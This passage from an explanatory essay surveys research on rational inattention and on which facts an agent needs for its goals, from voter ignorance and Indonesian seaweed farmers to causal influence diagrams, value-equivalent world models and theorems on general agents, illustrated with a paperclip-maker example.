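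In Matějka and McKay's model, the agent also chooses what to look at. In their example, a traveler can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. The train's payoff is known, while each bus may be fast, with a payoff of 1, or slow, with a payoff of 0. If the train's payoff is at least 1, the traveler should ignore the buses. If the train's payoff is one half and exactly one bus is fast, the traveler should ignore the train and try to find out which bus is fast. If the buses always run at the same speed, the traveler has no reason to study both. In general, a rationally inattentive agent never spends effort distinguishing two signals that would lead it to the same action.

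### Counting red and blue balls

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested these ideas on students in New York. Each student saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on the number of red balls. There was no time limit, so anyone could get the right answer by counting. Very few did, which suggests that the students found counting too much trouble for the reward.

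In one experiment, a screen was equally likely to show 49 or 51 red balls, and 52 students earned points toward a chance of winning $40 by identifying which. As the reward for a correct answer rose from 5 points to 95, average accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. Dean and Neligh found that 81% of the students did not depart significantly from choosing information as if they were weighing its benefit against some cost. This test is fairly easy to pass, because it mainly requires students not to become less accurate as the reward rises.

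The specific cost function in Matějka and McKay's model fits much less well. If every student had the same λ, students who were 67% accurate for 5 points would be more than 99% accurate for 40 points. Students differ, so averages can mislead, but Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the model predicts in 66 of the 221 comparisons and significantly faster in 8.

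Another experiment, by Dean and Neligh, showed more directly that people change how hard they look. It offered 28 students a safe 50 points or a gamble that paid slightly more if a screen showed 51 red balls and less if it showed 49. When there were 51, the students chose the gamble 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This gave the students a good reason to look carefully, and if they saw that there were 51 red balls, the original gamble was their best choice. When there were 51, they now chose it 56% of the time. If they had been looking only as hard as before, adding an option could not have made them more likely to choose an existing one.

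Dean and Neligh also tested whether people stop looking when they should. They told 54 students that one state was more likely than the other, and used each student's earlier accuracy to predict whether looking would still be worthwhile. Among those who should have stopped looking and always chosen the action suited to the more likely state, only about 30% did so. Among those who should have kept looking, between 0% and 13% always chose that action. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most of the students who should have stopped looking sometimes chose the other action.

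In a last experiment, 23 students judged whether there were more red balls or more blue. Matějka and McKay's model predicts that mistakes will be equally common with 51 red balls or 60, since the payoffs are the same, but the students made more mistakes when the number of red balls was near 50. These tests therefore give more support to the general idea that people weigh the value of looking against its cost than to the model's formula for that cost.

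Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a survey in New Zealand in which managers knew more about the economy when they expected to change their prices soon or faced more competitors. They also describe a monthly contest for professional forecasters in Brazil. On the day of the contest, more forecasters update their inflation forecasts, and the updated forecasts are more accurate.

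### The unasked question

According to Clemson University, the biggest problem with the theory of rational ignorance is how an agent can judge what a fact is worth before learning it. The usual answer is that the agent can average over the possible results, as the maker did when it valued the survey without knowing what lay under site B. But this doesn't help an agent that has never thought of the question, or whose credences are badly wrong.

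Friedman thinks most voters are in this position. In his opening essay for Cato Unbound, he cites a survey in which 70% of American voters said their votes really matter. In a poll four months before the 2012 presidential election, 90% said they already knew what they needed to know about Barack Obama, and 69% said the same of Mitt Romney. If so, they saw no need for further study because they thought society was simple, not because they had weighed the value of studying and found it too low. Society's complexity was an "unknown unknown" to them.

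*Three Concluding Points on Rational Ignorance*, in Cato Unbound, argues that a person who votes for one candidate instead of tossing a coin must believe they know enough to choose, so they cannot have deliberately left themselves underinformed by their own standards.

Ilya Somin, the legal scholar whose book Friedman was criticizing, replied that people set lower standards for less important decisions. In Cato Unbound's *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013), he says he is confident enough to call *The Hunger Games* the best film of 2012 without having seen most of its competitors, but would study the matter much more carefully if he alone were awarding the Oscar. He makes the same point in Cato Unbound's *Concluding Remarks* (2013) with the example of a driver who doesn't search the whole town for the cheapest gas but still doesn't choose a station at random.

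This seems a good answer to the logical argument. Someone can know enough to choose without knowing everything that could improve the choice. A voter with a 60% chance of picking the better candidate has a reason to vote for the one they pick, but may have no reason to spend 40 hours raising that chance to 80%.

It is harder to say whether voters reason this way, even roughly. Somin argues that they need not know the exact odds, just as people traded according to comparative advantage long before economists described it. He notes that in 2010, two-thirds of Americans did not know that the economy had grown over the previous year, although most called the economy the most important issue. In Cato Unbound's *Why Ignorant Voting is Rational* (2013), he calls this a "known unknown", because anyone who cares about the economy can see that its growth is relevant. Friedman answers that the importance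 of a fact is never self-evident. A voter may judge the economy by unemployment and not know that growth is a separate question.

Somin's other evidence is that political knowledge has hardly increased in decades, despite more education and the arrival of the internet. This supports him less than it seems to, because rationally ignorant people should also learn more when information becomes easier to get, unless it is worth so little to them that it still doesn't justify the effort. That may well be true of a voter whose study is worth a fiftieth of a cent, but it means that the lack of growth in knowledge fits both accounts.

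A better test is to raise the stakes. According to Somin, Friedman accepts that most people would learn more if they sat on a small committee choosing the president. Friedman thinks they would learn more because they would have to justify their views to the others, while Somin thinks it is because they would have more influence. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people a decisive vote that they never have to explain. The answer also matters in practice because, as Somin notes, people who don't realize what they are missing might only need to be told, but rationally ignorant people would still have no incentive to learn.

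### What the seaweed farmers overlooked

An agent can also know that a variable exists and wrongly dismiss it. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who had an average of 18 years' experience. The farmers tie pieces of raw seaweed, called pods, to lines in shallow water and harvest them after 35 to 40 days. Almost all of the 489 farmers surveyed could say how far apart their lines were, but 86% could not say how large their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size.

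The researchers then ran trials on 117 farmers' plots. For some farmers, they sorted the pods already cut by size into small, medium and large. Switching from the average size to the best of these three would raise the typical farmer's income by an estimated 7%. For others, they planted pods of a wider range of weights, and the estimated gain rose to 38%. These projections assume stable prices, but they are large. By contrast, most farmers already spaced their pods about 15 centimeters apart, and for 80% of those tested this was better than 20 centimeters.

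The farmers had been producing the evidence themselves, because they cut pods of many sizes every season. They also watched the trials and helped with the planting and weighing, but this had no significant effect on the sizes they used afterward. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of results from the farmer's own plot. Farmers who received a table later used pods about 7 grams larger than the comparison group's, relative to where each group had started. That estimate is only weakly significant, but it differs clearly from the effect of the trial alone.

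Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which each farmer decides what to track by weighing the expected benefit against the effort. A farmer who thinks pod size is very unlikely to matter does not track it. Without a record of pod sizes, the farmer cannot see that larger or smaller pods grow better, and so keeps the mistaken belief.

To the farmer, this looks just like rational ignorance, because the expected benefit of tracking pod size is less than the cost. The difference is whether the farmer's credences are accurate. In standard models of rational inattention, agents know what deserves their attention, so their loss from ignoring something is at most the cost of attending to it. In Hanna and colleagues' model, the loss can be of any size, even when the cost of attention is very small.

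Hanna and colleagues compare the farmers to doctors who for years dismissed the suggestion that washing their hands might save patients. The farmers, too, had not simply failed to imagine that pods have sizes. Friedman's voters, if he is right about them, have never considered the question. A rationally ignorant agent has considered it, or could have, and has sound reasons for not pursuing it.

One partial remedy is to count every use a discovery could have. Suppose a farmer has a credence of only 1% that pod size matters. If it does, the right size would raise the income from each harvest by 30%. Tracking size for one harvest costs 1% of a harvest's income, which is more than the expected gain of 0.3% from using the result for a single harvest. But if the farmer could use the result for 100 harvests, one careful test would be worth an expected 30% of one harvest's income, so a farmer who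 looks that far ahead should run the test.

An agent that will face many similar decisions therefore has a reason to check some of the things it usually ignores, and Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that it could do this without any curiosity. Such checks will still miss some mistakes, because no rule based on the agent's own credences can protect it from every error in them. If the farmer's credence were one in ten thousand, for example, the test would be worth 0.3% of a harvest and would not seem worth running.

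### Deciding how long to decide

The maker used computation to find that the survey was worth 22.4 clips. Perhaps it should first have checked whether that calculation was worth doing, but the check would also take computation, and so would deciding whether to make the check. If every decision needs an earlier decision about how long to think, the agent never gets started.

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating computations as actions with costs and benefits. The value of a computation is

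The net value of learning a fact is the expected utility of the action the agent would choose after learning it, minus the expected utility of the action that looks best now, minus the utility lost to the time learning takes.

A chess program gives one move a 60% chance of winning and another 55%. Ten more seconds of analysis are equally likely to raise or lower its estimate for the second move by 10 percentage points. If the estimate rises to 65%, the program will switch moves and gain 5 points, so the analysis is worth 2.5 points on average. If using those ten seconds lowers its chance of winning by 1 point, the net gain is 1.5 points and the program should continue. If the analysis could move the estimate by only 4 points, it could not change the choice of move, and the program should play at once. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarizes Russell and Wefald's account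 and lists the same two reasons not to compute, which are that the delay does more harm than the computation does good, or that the result cannot make a difference.

This does not remove the regress by itself, because the program still has to estimate how much its analysis might change. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) points out that choosing computations optimally is also intractable, and proposes learning a policy for choosing them. The method relies on the value of information lying between two quantities that are easier to estimate: the value of looking once more and the value of perfect information. After one "poor" survey, for example, the next survey alone is worth nothing to the paperclip maker, while perfect information is worth 14.3 clips. The learned policy estimates where the true value lies between such limits.

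In practice, the regress ends when an agent relies on a habit without first calculating whether to. Designers or a training process can do the work of forming the habit once, and the agent can then use it in thousands of decisions. The habit only has to be good enough to justify the small effort of using it. But a habit formed in one kind of situation may fail in another, and the agent may then stop thinking too early for the same reason that the farmers never measured their pods.

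### When learning becomes cheap

A capable AI system could greatly reduce the cost of many kinds of learning. In the example with two equally likely states, cutting the price of a nat from 2 to 0.2 raises the chance of a correct choice from 0.62 to 0.99. If an AI could study the candidates and cast the vote for a hundredth of a cent, Downs's selfish voter should pay for it in Colorado, but a selfish voter with average odds of deciding the election still should not. An AI with cheap computation can also check more of the variables that it would otherwise dismiss.

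Other costs may not fall as quickly. Faster computation does not make seaweed grow sooner, and a drill still has to get through the rock. If a person has to read and act on what the AI finds, their attention may become the main cost.

Even cheap computation is also limited at any given moment, and an agent that uses it to learn one fact has less left for learning others. Matějka and McKay note that for an agent with a fixed capacity, λ is a shadow cost, meaning the value of what the agent could have done with the last unit of capacity. Suppose the maker has 100 free units of computation to use before it has to choose a site. A full geological model would use all 100 and be worth 30 clips. Five smaller analyses would use 20 each, and each would add 8 clips whether or not the maker did the others. The maker should do the five analyses, for a total of 40 clips, instead of building the model,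 even though the model would be well worth building if the computation had no other use.

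## Which facts a single fixed goal requires

Before an agent divides a limited budget among the facts it could learn, it can set aside those that could not help it. For an agent with one fixed goal, these facts can be defined exactly. Let V(S) be the highest expected utility the agent can achieve if it observes the facts in a set S before acting, not counting the resources used to observe them. A fact is goal-relevant if adding it to at least one such set raises V, and irrelevant otherwise. Each of the paperclip maker's two switches is goal-relevant, because observing it in addition to the other switch raises V.

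A relevant fact can still be redundant. Suppose the maker has two identical copies of the drill core report and no other evidence about the ore. Either copy alone raises V from 100 to 140 clips, but adds nothing once the maker has the other. If the maker threw out every item that added nothing to the rest, it would throw out both copies. It has to drop one and then reassess the other.

Relevance also depends on what the agent can do. A maker that can get 100 clips from site A doesn't need to know whether poor ore at site B would yield 10 clips or 30. If site A would yield only 25, a maker that found poor ore at site B would need to know, because the answer determines which site would yield more.

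### How much an agent knows and what it can tell apart

An agent can know a lot about its surroundings and still lack the one distinction it needs. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) work through every case in a world with four equally likely states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Their agent sorts the states into groups and can tell two states apart only if they are in different groups. They measure its knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

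Suppose the task is to name the left digit. An agent that only distinguishes {00, 01} from {10, 11} keeps one bit and is always right. Another agent recognizes 01 and 11 individually but cannot tell 00 from 10. Half the time it knows the exact state (two bits), and half the time it has narrowed four states to two (one bit), so it keeps 1.5 bits on average. But the states it confuses have different left digits, so it can be right at most 75% of the time.

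| Groups the agent can tell apart | Bits kept | Best accuracy: left digit | Best accuracy: right digit | Best accuracy: do the digits differ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {00, 01}, {10, 11} | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| {00, 11}, {01, 10} | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| {00, 10}, {01}, {11} | 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last task in the table is the maker's two-switch task. The maker has to look at both switches, but afterward it only needs to remember whether they match. From that one bit, it can't tell how either switch is set.

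Losing distinctions alone never improves an agent's best accuracy. If an agent splits one of its groups in two, it can still treat both halves alike, so its best accuracy cannot fall. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked all 135 such comparisons on the three tasks; accuracy rose in 90 and stayed the same in 45. An agent with less information can do better only when it keeps a distinction that the other agent lacks. When the researchers compared every pair of groupings on single tasks and mixtures of tasks, the more informed agent did better in 296 cases and the less informed one in 60.

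Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues had in mind the debate over whether evolution favors true perception when they built the model, and they present it as an illustration of established theory. In 1953, the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by the decisions they make possible. The counts would change with other tasks, but the 1.5-bit agent shows that counting bits is not a reliable way to judge how well an agent is informed for its goal.

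### A test that needs only a diagram

We can sometimes tell that a fact is useless to an agent even if we don't know any probabilities or payoffs. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each variable, one for the agent's decision, and one for its utility. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

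In their example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades, and the program's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Race affects which high school a student attends, the high school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Accuracy depends on the grade and the prediction. The program's inputs are each applicant's high school and gender. By assumption, gender has no effect on education, so its only arrow goes into the prediction.

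Everitt and colleagues call an observation material if removing its arrow into the decision would lower the best expected utility the agent can reach. To test a variable that the agent does not yet observe, one first adds an arrow from it to the decision. The test then works like this:

1. Trace every route from the variable to the utility, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Count the decision as something the agent observes.
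2. Look at each variable along the route. If the agent observes it, the route is closed there, because the agent already has whatever information would pass through.
3. Reverse this rule where two arrows on the route meet head to head. The route is closed there unless the agent observes the variable where they meet, or something that variable affects.
4. If every route is closed, the observation cannot help.

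The high school passes the test because the program sees neither education nor the grade, so the route through them to accuracy is open. Gender fails because both of its routes to accuracy are closed. One runs straight through the prediction and is closed there. The other runs from gender to the prediction, back to the high school and on through education, and is closed at the high school. Race would also fail if the program could see it, since the program already sees the high school. If the program couldn't see the high school, race would be a useful clue to it.

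The paperclip maker illustrates the rule about arrows that meet head to head. Suppose its survey instrument is perfectly accurate, but someone may have swapped the wires, reversing every reading. The maker thinks a swap is as likely as not, so the reading alone is worthless. Learning only whether the wires were swapped is also worthless, because the wires have no effect on the ore. But the ore and the wires both have arrows into the reading, so once the maker sees the reading, a path opens from the wires to the ore and on to the number of clips. Together the two facts are worth 40 clips, as much as the drill core.

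For problems with one decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the diagram alone could correctly rule out more variables. If every route is closed, the variable is worthless whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If a route is open, some probabilities and payoffs that fit the diagram give the variable value, but the actual ones may not. For example, a survey that is right 54% of the time passes the test but is worth nothing to the maker. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the test to a class of problems with several decisions.

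In a realistic diagram, nearly every physical variable would have an open route to the number of paperclips, perhaps through the weather, the price of iron or other people's behavior. The test would therefore rule out few facts. When a paperclip maker ignored a fact, it would usually be because learning it would take more resources than it was worth.

The diagrams also show that an agent may track more than it needs. The program never sees an applicant's race, but race affects which high school the applicant attended, so the best predictions can still vary with race. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive. In their example, it disappears if the university withholds the high school from the program.

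### Models that are right about what matters

The same idea applies to an agent's world model, the information it uses to predict how its environment will change, including in response to its actions. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, a model gives the expected reward for each action in each state and the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the total reward an agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less.

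Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, roughly, two models are interchangeable for planning if each policy the agent considers has the same value under both.

In the true model, site B yields 200 clips with probability 0.4 and 20 clips otherwise. A simpler model, in which B yields exactly 92 clips, is false because the site never yields that number. A maker that has to choose a site now can still use either model. Under both, mining B yields an expected 92 clips and mining A yields 100. If the maker can also use the 80% survey, it can mine B after a "rich" result and A otherwise. This policy yields an expected 122.4 clips under the true model but only about 96.5 under the simpler one, so a maker that relied on the simpler model would wrongly turn down the survey.

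The 2020 definition is stricter than this example suggests. It compares single steps of the calculation instead of final values. Take a policy and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update for state s is

expected reward now + γ × expected v of the next state,

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every combination, in every state. As these sets grow, fewer models qualify. With all policies and all functions, only the true model is left.

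Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, went on to require only that each policy the agent considers have the same value in the model as in the real environment. Many models can meet this requirement even when the agent considers every policy, and planning with any of them gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment. The model can be completely wrong about how a feature of the environment changes if that feature doesn't affect the value of any policy. The guarantee of an optimal policy can fail if the agent leaves out even one policy, as the maker did with its survey, because that policy might be the best one.

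*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulated grid with a wall and a single door. Some features of the grid matter for the task, but six do not, including a color that stays fixed and the position of an object that moves at random. When the agent's model was noisy only about irrelevant features, its path was indistinguishable from that of an agent with a perfect model. Because the researchers built the grid so that those features could not matter, the result mainly confirms that the planning worked as intended.

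They also score each feature by how much the best achievable value changes on average when only that feature changes. This score can miss goal-relevant facts. A maker that sees both switches can always get 100 clips, so flipping one switch doesn't change the best achievable value, even though it changes which button is right. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) gives two standards for what an agent's internal state should preserve: the best achievable value, or the value of each action. Only the second standard distinguishes between switch settings that require different buttons.

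The practical case for value equivalence comes from models with limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues trained some restricted models to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to be value equivalent. They then used each model to find a policy and tried it in the real environment. The policies from the value-equivalent models did better in a grid of four rooms, a catching game and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. In the first two, the advantage was especially clear for the most restricted models.

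MuZero, a well-known game-playing program from DeepMind, seems to work in a similar way. It learns its model from rewards, values and choices of action, without having to predict what will appear on the screen. In their later paper, Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. They used this result to modify MuZero and found a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

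### Choosing a model that fits

An agent may be too limited to learn even the simplest value-equivalent model. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, propose a way for such an agent to choose what to leave out. The agent acts in a series of episodes and starts with credences about which environment it is in. Its designer chooses the largest average distortion, D, that the agent may accept. Distortion is the largest squared difference between the Bellman updates of the true and simplified models, over all the states, policies and functions that matter for planning. In each episode, the agent does the following:

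1. It works out a compression, which is a rule for replacing each environment it thinks possible with a simplified one. The compression should keep as few bits about the true environment as possible without letting the average distortion exceed D.
2. It draws one environment at random, according to its current credences.
3. It applies the compression to get a simplified environment.
4. It finds the best policy for the simplified environment.
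5. It follows that policy for the episode and observes what happens.
6. It updates its credences about the true environment and starts again.

Without steps 1 and 3, this is a standard method called posterior sampling, which keeps trying to learn the whole environment. Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of an environment made of many smaller ones running at the same time, where the nth can add at most 1/n to the reward. An agent using posterior sampling will try to learn about all of them, while one that tolerates some distortion can concentrate on those with the largest rewards.

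An agent should not ignore all the small contributions just because each one is tiny, since they can add up. With a thousand parts, the last 900 could together add as much as 2.3 to the reward at each step, compared with 5.2 for the first 100.

If the designer knows the agent's capacity instead of the acceptable distortion, the agent can look for the compression with the least distortion that fits into R bits. Over K episodes of H steps each, its expected loss compared with the best policy is then at most

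√(ΓKR) + 2KH√D,

where D is now the smallest average distortion possible with R bits. Γ is an upper limit on the square of the expected loss in an episode for each unit of information gained. The first term is the loss while learning the simplified environment, and it shrinks per episode as K grows. The second is the price of simplifying, and it never shrinks. With 10 steps per episode and D = 0.0001, it is at most 0.2 per episode, out of a possible reward of 10. More capacity raises the first term and lowers the second, so an agent with more capacity may take longer to learn but can do better in the end.

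The bound assumes that a limit Γ exists, but Arumugam and Van Roy do not prove that it does. They also leave open how to use the method in large, complicated environments. Finding the best compression could take a lot of computation, and the agent still has to update its credences about the full environment.

An agent can also be limited in how much information passes from its beliefs into its choices. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulate an agent that is penalized for each nat of this information. It chooses among three slot machines that it expects to give average rewards of −1, 0 and 1, though it is unsure about each. When the penalty is small, the agent tries all three. As the penalty grows, it gives up the worst machine, then the middle one, and always plays the best. At very large penalties it chooses at random,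 but this cannot be ideal, because always playing the best machine uses no information either.

### Twenty bits about a large environment

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate exactly how much information about the environment a successful policy must contain, for a simple kind of environment with n states and m actions. Each action in each state has n probabilities, one for each possible next state. These must add up to one, so only n − 1 of them are free to vary, which gives nm(n − 1) free probabilities altogether.

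Harwood and colleagues imagine an observer who starts with a uniform prior, treating all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal for some reward that depends on the state and is not the same in every state. They prove that this gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. The proof has four steps:

1. A policy that picks one of m actions in each of n states is one of mⁿ possible policies.
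2. Take an environment where one policy is optimal, and compare it with any other policy. In every state where the two differ, swap the effects of the actions they choose. The other policy is now optimal. Because the swap does not change the volume of a set of environments, every policy must be optimal in an equal share of them.
3. Ties between policies have zero probability, so almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy.
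4. Learning which policy is optimal therefore rules out all but 1/mⁿ of the possible environments. This is worth log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

| States | Actions | Bits in an optimal policy | Free transition probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2,000 | 3,996,000 |

With two states and two actions, if one state has the higher reward, the best policy always picks the action more likely to lead there. An observer can learn from the policy's bits which action that is in each state, but not how likely either action is to lead there. With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy carries 20 bits, whereas recording all 360 probabilities to the nearest hundredth would take well over a thousand.

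The number of bits depends on the prior, but it is the same for any reward that meets the conditions, even though different rewards can make different facts matter. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabeled. Other priors can lower the number, for example if the observer already expects one action to be best almost everywhere. No prior can raise it, because identifying one of mⁿ policies gives at most n log₂ m bits.

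A table that lists one action for each of 10 states holds all 20 bits, and an agent could follow it without predicting anything. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent has a world model in any ordinary sense. It also does not show how much an agent must learn to find the policy. The agent might have to estimate many of the 360 probabilities before it could tell which actions were best, and could then forget them.

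The result also covers only optimal policies that use no randomness or memory, in environments where the agent always sees the exact state. A slightly suboptimal agent might need less information, and an agent that has to infer its state from partial observations would face a different problem. Theorems about agents with many goals reach stronger conclusions about world models, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) finds that agents' implicit representations of the world improve as their number of goals grows.

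### When it is safe to prune

An agent should not keep an irrelevant fact if keeping it has any cost. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for an agent that builds its model from a list of possible elements, such as variables and causal links. A model's score is the number of goals the agent achieves when planning with it, minus λ times the total cost of its elements. An element is goal-irrelevant if adding it to a model never changes the number of goals achieved.

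The theorem assumes that the list of elements is finite, each element has a positive cost, the costs add up, and the score reflects exactly which goals each model achieves. Dai and colleagues show that if λ is also small enough, every model with the highest score achieves as many goals as possible at the lowest possible cost. Such a model contains no irrelevant elements, because removing one would lower the total cost without losing a goal.

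Suppose the maker's only goal is to be certain of getting 100 clips from the machine with two switches. It can include the left switch, the right switch and the phase of the moon in its model, and each one it includes lowers the model's score by λ. If λ is 0.2, a model with both switches scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Adding the moon lowers the score to 0.4, and an empty model scores 0. If λ is 0.6, the model with both switches scores −0.2, so the empty model is best. The maker should therefore keep the switches only if λ is small, but it should drop the moon whenever λ is above zero.

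A real agent has to estimate which elements help, usually from a limited number of trials. Dai and colleagues tested a program that uses a language model to propose elements and keeps only those that seem useful enough to justify including. They compared it with a version that kept every element that worked reliably. On new levels of two simple grid games, the selective program succeeded 47% and 48% of the time, and the other version 3% and 6%. These averages come from only three runs, but the differences are large.

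The selective program also failed on a new level that required placing two pairs of objects next to each other. None of the goals that the language model had proposed during training involved a relation between two objects, so representing "next to" had never been worth the resources it required. The program succeeded less than 15% of the time, as did all the methods it was compared with. An agent can safely discard what is irrelevant to its goal only if it has learned from its trials what the goal requires.

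### What the paperclip maker keeps

Suppose the maker has a single job. It will choose between site A and site B, smelt the iron, press one button on the machine with two switches, and stop. It wants as many clips as possible, and storing facts uses a little iron.

| Fact | Keep or drop? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site A will yield enough iron for 100 clips | Keep | The maker needs this to judge whether site B is better. |
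| Whether the ore at site B is rich | Keep | If it is, the maker should switch from A to B. |
| Whether the survey instrument's wires are swapped | Keep until the maker has interpreted the reading | The reading is useless without it. |
| The color of the rock at site B | Keep only if there is no drill core | Color may be a clue to how rich the ore is, but the core already gives the answer. |
| Whether poor ore at site B would yield 10 clips or 30 | Drop | Site A is better in both cases. |
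| Whether a rival plans to claim site A | Keep | The maker may have to act before the rival does. |
| The rival's favorite song | Drop | It does not help to predict what the rival will do about the site. |
| The temperature at which iron melts | Keep | The wrong furnace temperature would waste iron. |
| Who first measured that temperature | Drop | The furnace setting is the same whoever measured it. |
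| Whether the two switches match | Keep | The right button depends on it. |
| The position of the left switch | Drop once the maker knows whether the switches match | It has no further use. |
| The phase of the moon | Drop | It makes no difference to any choice the maker has. |

The reasons for dropping a fact hold only while the maker's situation stays as described. If a flood cut site A's yield to 25 clips, the maker might need to know the yield of poor ore at site B. How much a dropped fact matters depends on whether the maker can recover it. The maker can quickly check the left switch again, but if the only test of the poor ore used up the sample, the result may be worth keeping even though the maker has no use for it now.

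## Which facts many goals or long plans require

The paperclip maker in the last section had one short job. Most agents that people call capable have to do many things, or one thing that takes many steps. In both cases, more facts become relevant to their goals.

In the small world with four states (00, 01, 10 and 11), one bit was enough to name the left digit, or to name the right one. An agent that may have to name either digit has to tell all four states apart, because any two of them differ in at least one digit. It can then also work out whether the two digits differ, although neither of its goals requires that.

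Long plans have a similar effect because small differences compound. Suppose the maker can use an old machine that works 30% of the time, or a new process whose stages each work with probability 0.99 or 0.95. If the process has one stage, it beats the old machine in either case, so the maker has no reason to find out which probability is correct. With 50 stages that must all work, the process succeeds 61% of the time at 0.99 but only 8% at 0.95, so the maker needs to know which probability is correct to choose the better option.

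### How choices reveal probabilities

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good at enough goals must have an accurate world model. A world model here is an estimate of the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for every s, a and s′. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. They also assume that the probabilities never change and that the agent always sees the exact state.

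The simplest goals in their paper are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal chains several of these in order. The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest chain. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot with a broken machine could meet its goal either by carrying out a series of repairs or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

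For every goal of depth n or less, an agent with failure rate δ must have at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues estimate P from the way the agent chooses between alternatives. Suppose that pulling a lever produces a clip with probability 0.3, and the agent has to pull it 10 times. The method works like this:

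1. Offer the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways: by getting at most r clips, or by getting more than r. It has to commit to one of them with its first action.
2. Start with r = 0 and raise it by one each time.
3. Note the value of r at which the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r".

The chance of getting more than 2 clips is 62%, and the chance of getting more than 3 is 35%, so a perfect agent switches at r = 3. An observer who knows the agent is perfect can infer that P is between 0.26 and 0.36 without seeing the lever. With 100 pulls, the agent switches at r = 30, so the observer can narrow P to between about 0.296 and 0.306.

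An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With 10 pulls and a δ of 0.5, it could switch only at 2, 3 or 4, because switching earlier or later would mean choosing an option less than half as likely to succeed as the better one. With a δ of 0.1, it has to switch at 3.

The same method works for any action in any state. The agent can always get back to the state and try again, so its chance of success depends only on P. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of P is at most

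√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability (P) | Goal depth (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The agent in the third row may be only a tenth as successful as a perfect one, but its choices still reveal P to within 0.07 because its goals are so long.

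The possible error in the last row is small, but nearly five times P. An agent could meet the standard while treating an event that happens once in a thousand tries as if it never happened. The goal depth would have to exceed 2,200 for the bound to fall as low as P. The agent might know about the rare event anyway, but the theorem doesn't require it to.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model. If its goals are all about the next state, it only has to know which action is most likely to reach the state it wants. An agent that prefers the left lever to the right one might think that the left lever works 90% of the time or 2% of the time. The same is true of the optimal policies that Harwood and colleagues studied.

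These theorems assume that the agent meets its standard on every goal. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, using random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth n they tried, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem suggests.

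The theorem shows that someone could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. It leaves open how the agent represents that information, or whether it has a separate internal model at all. Levine (2026) makes the same point about a related theorem in *Math for AI Safety*. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Agents that randomize or cannot see everything

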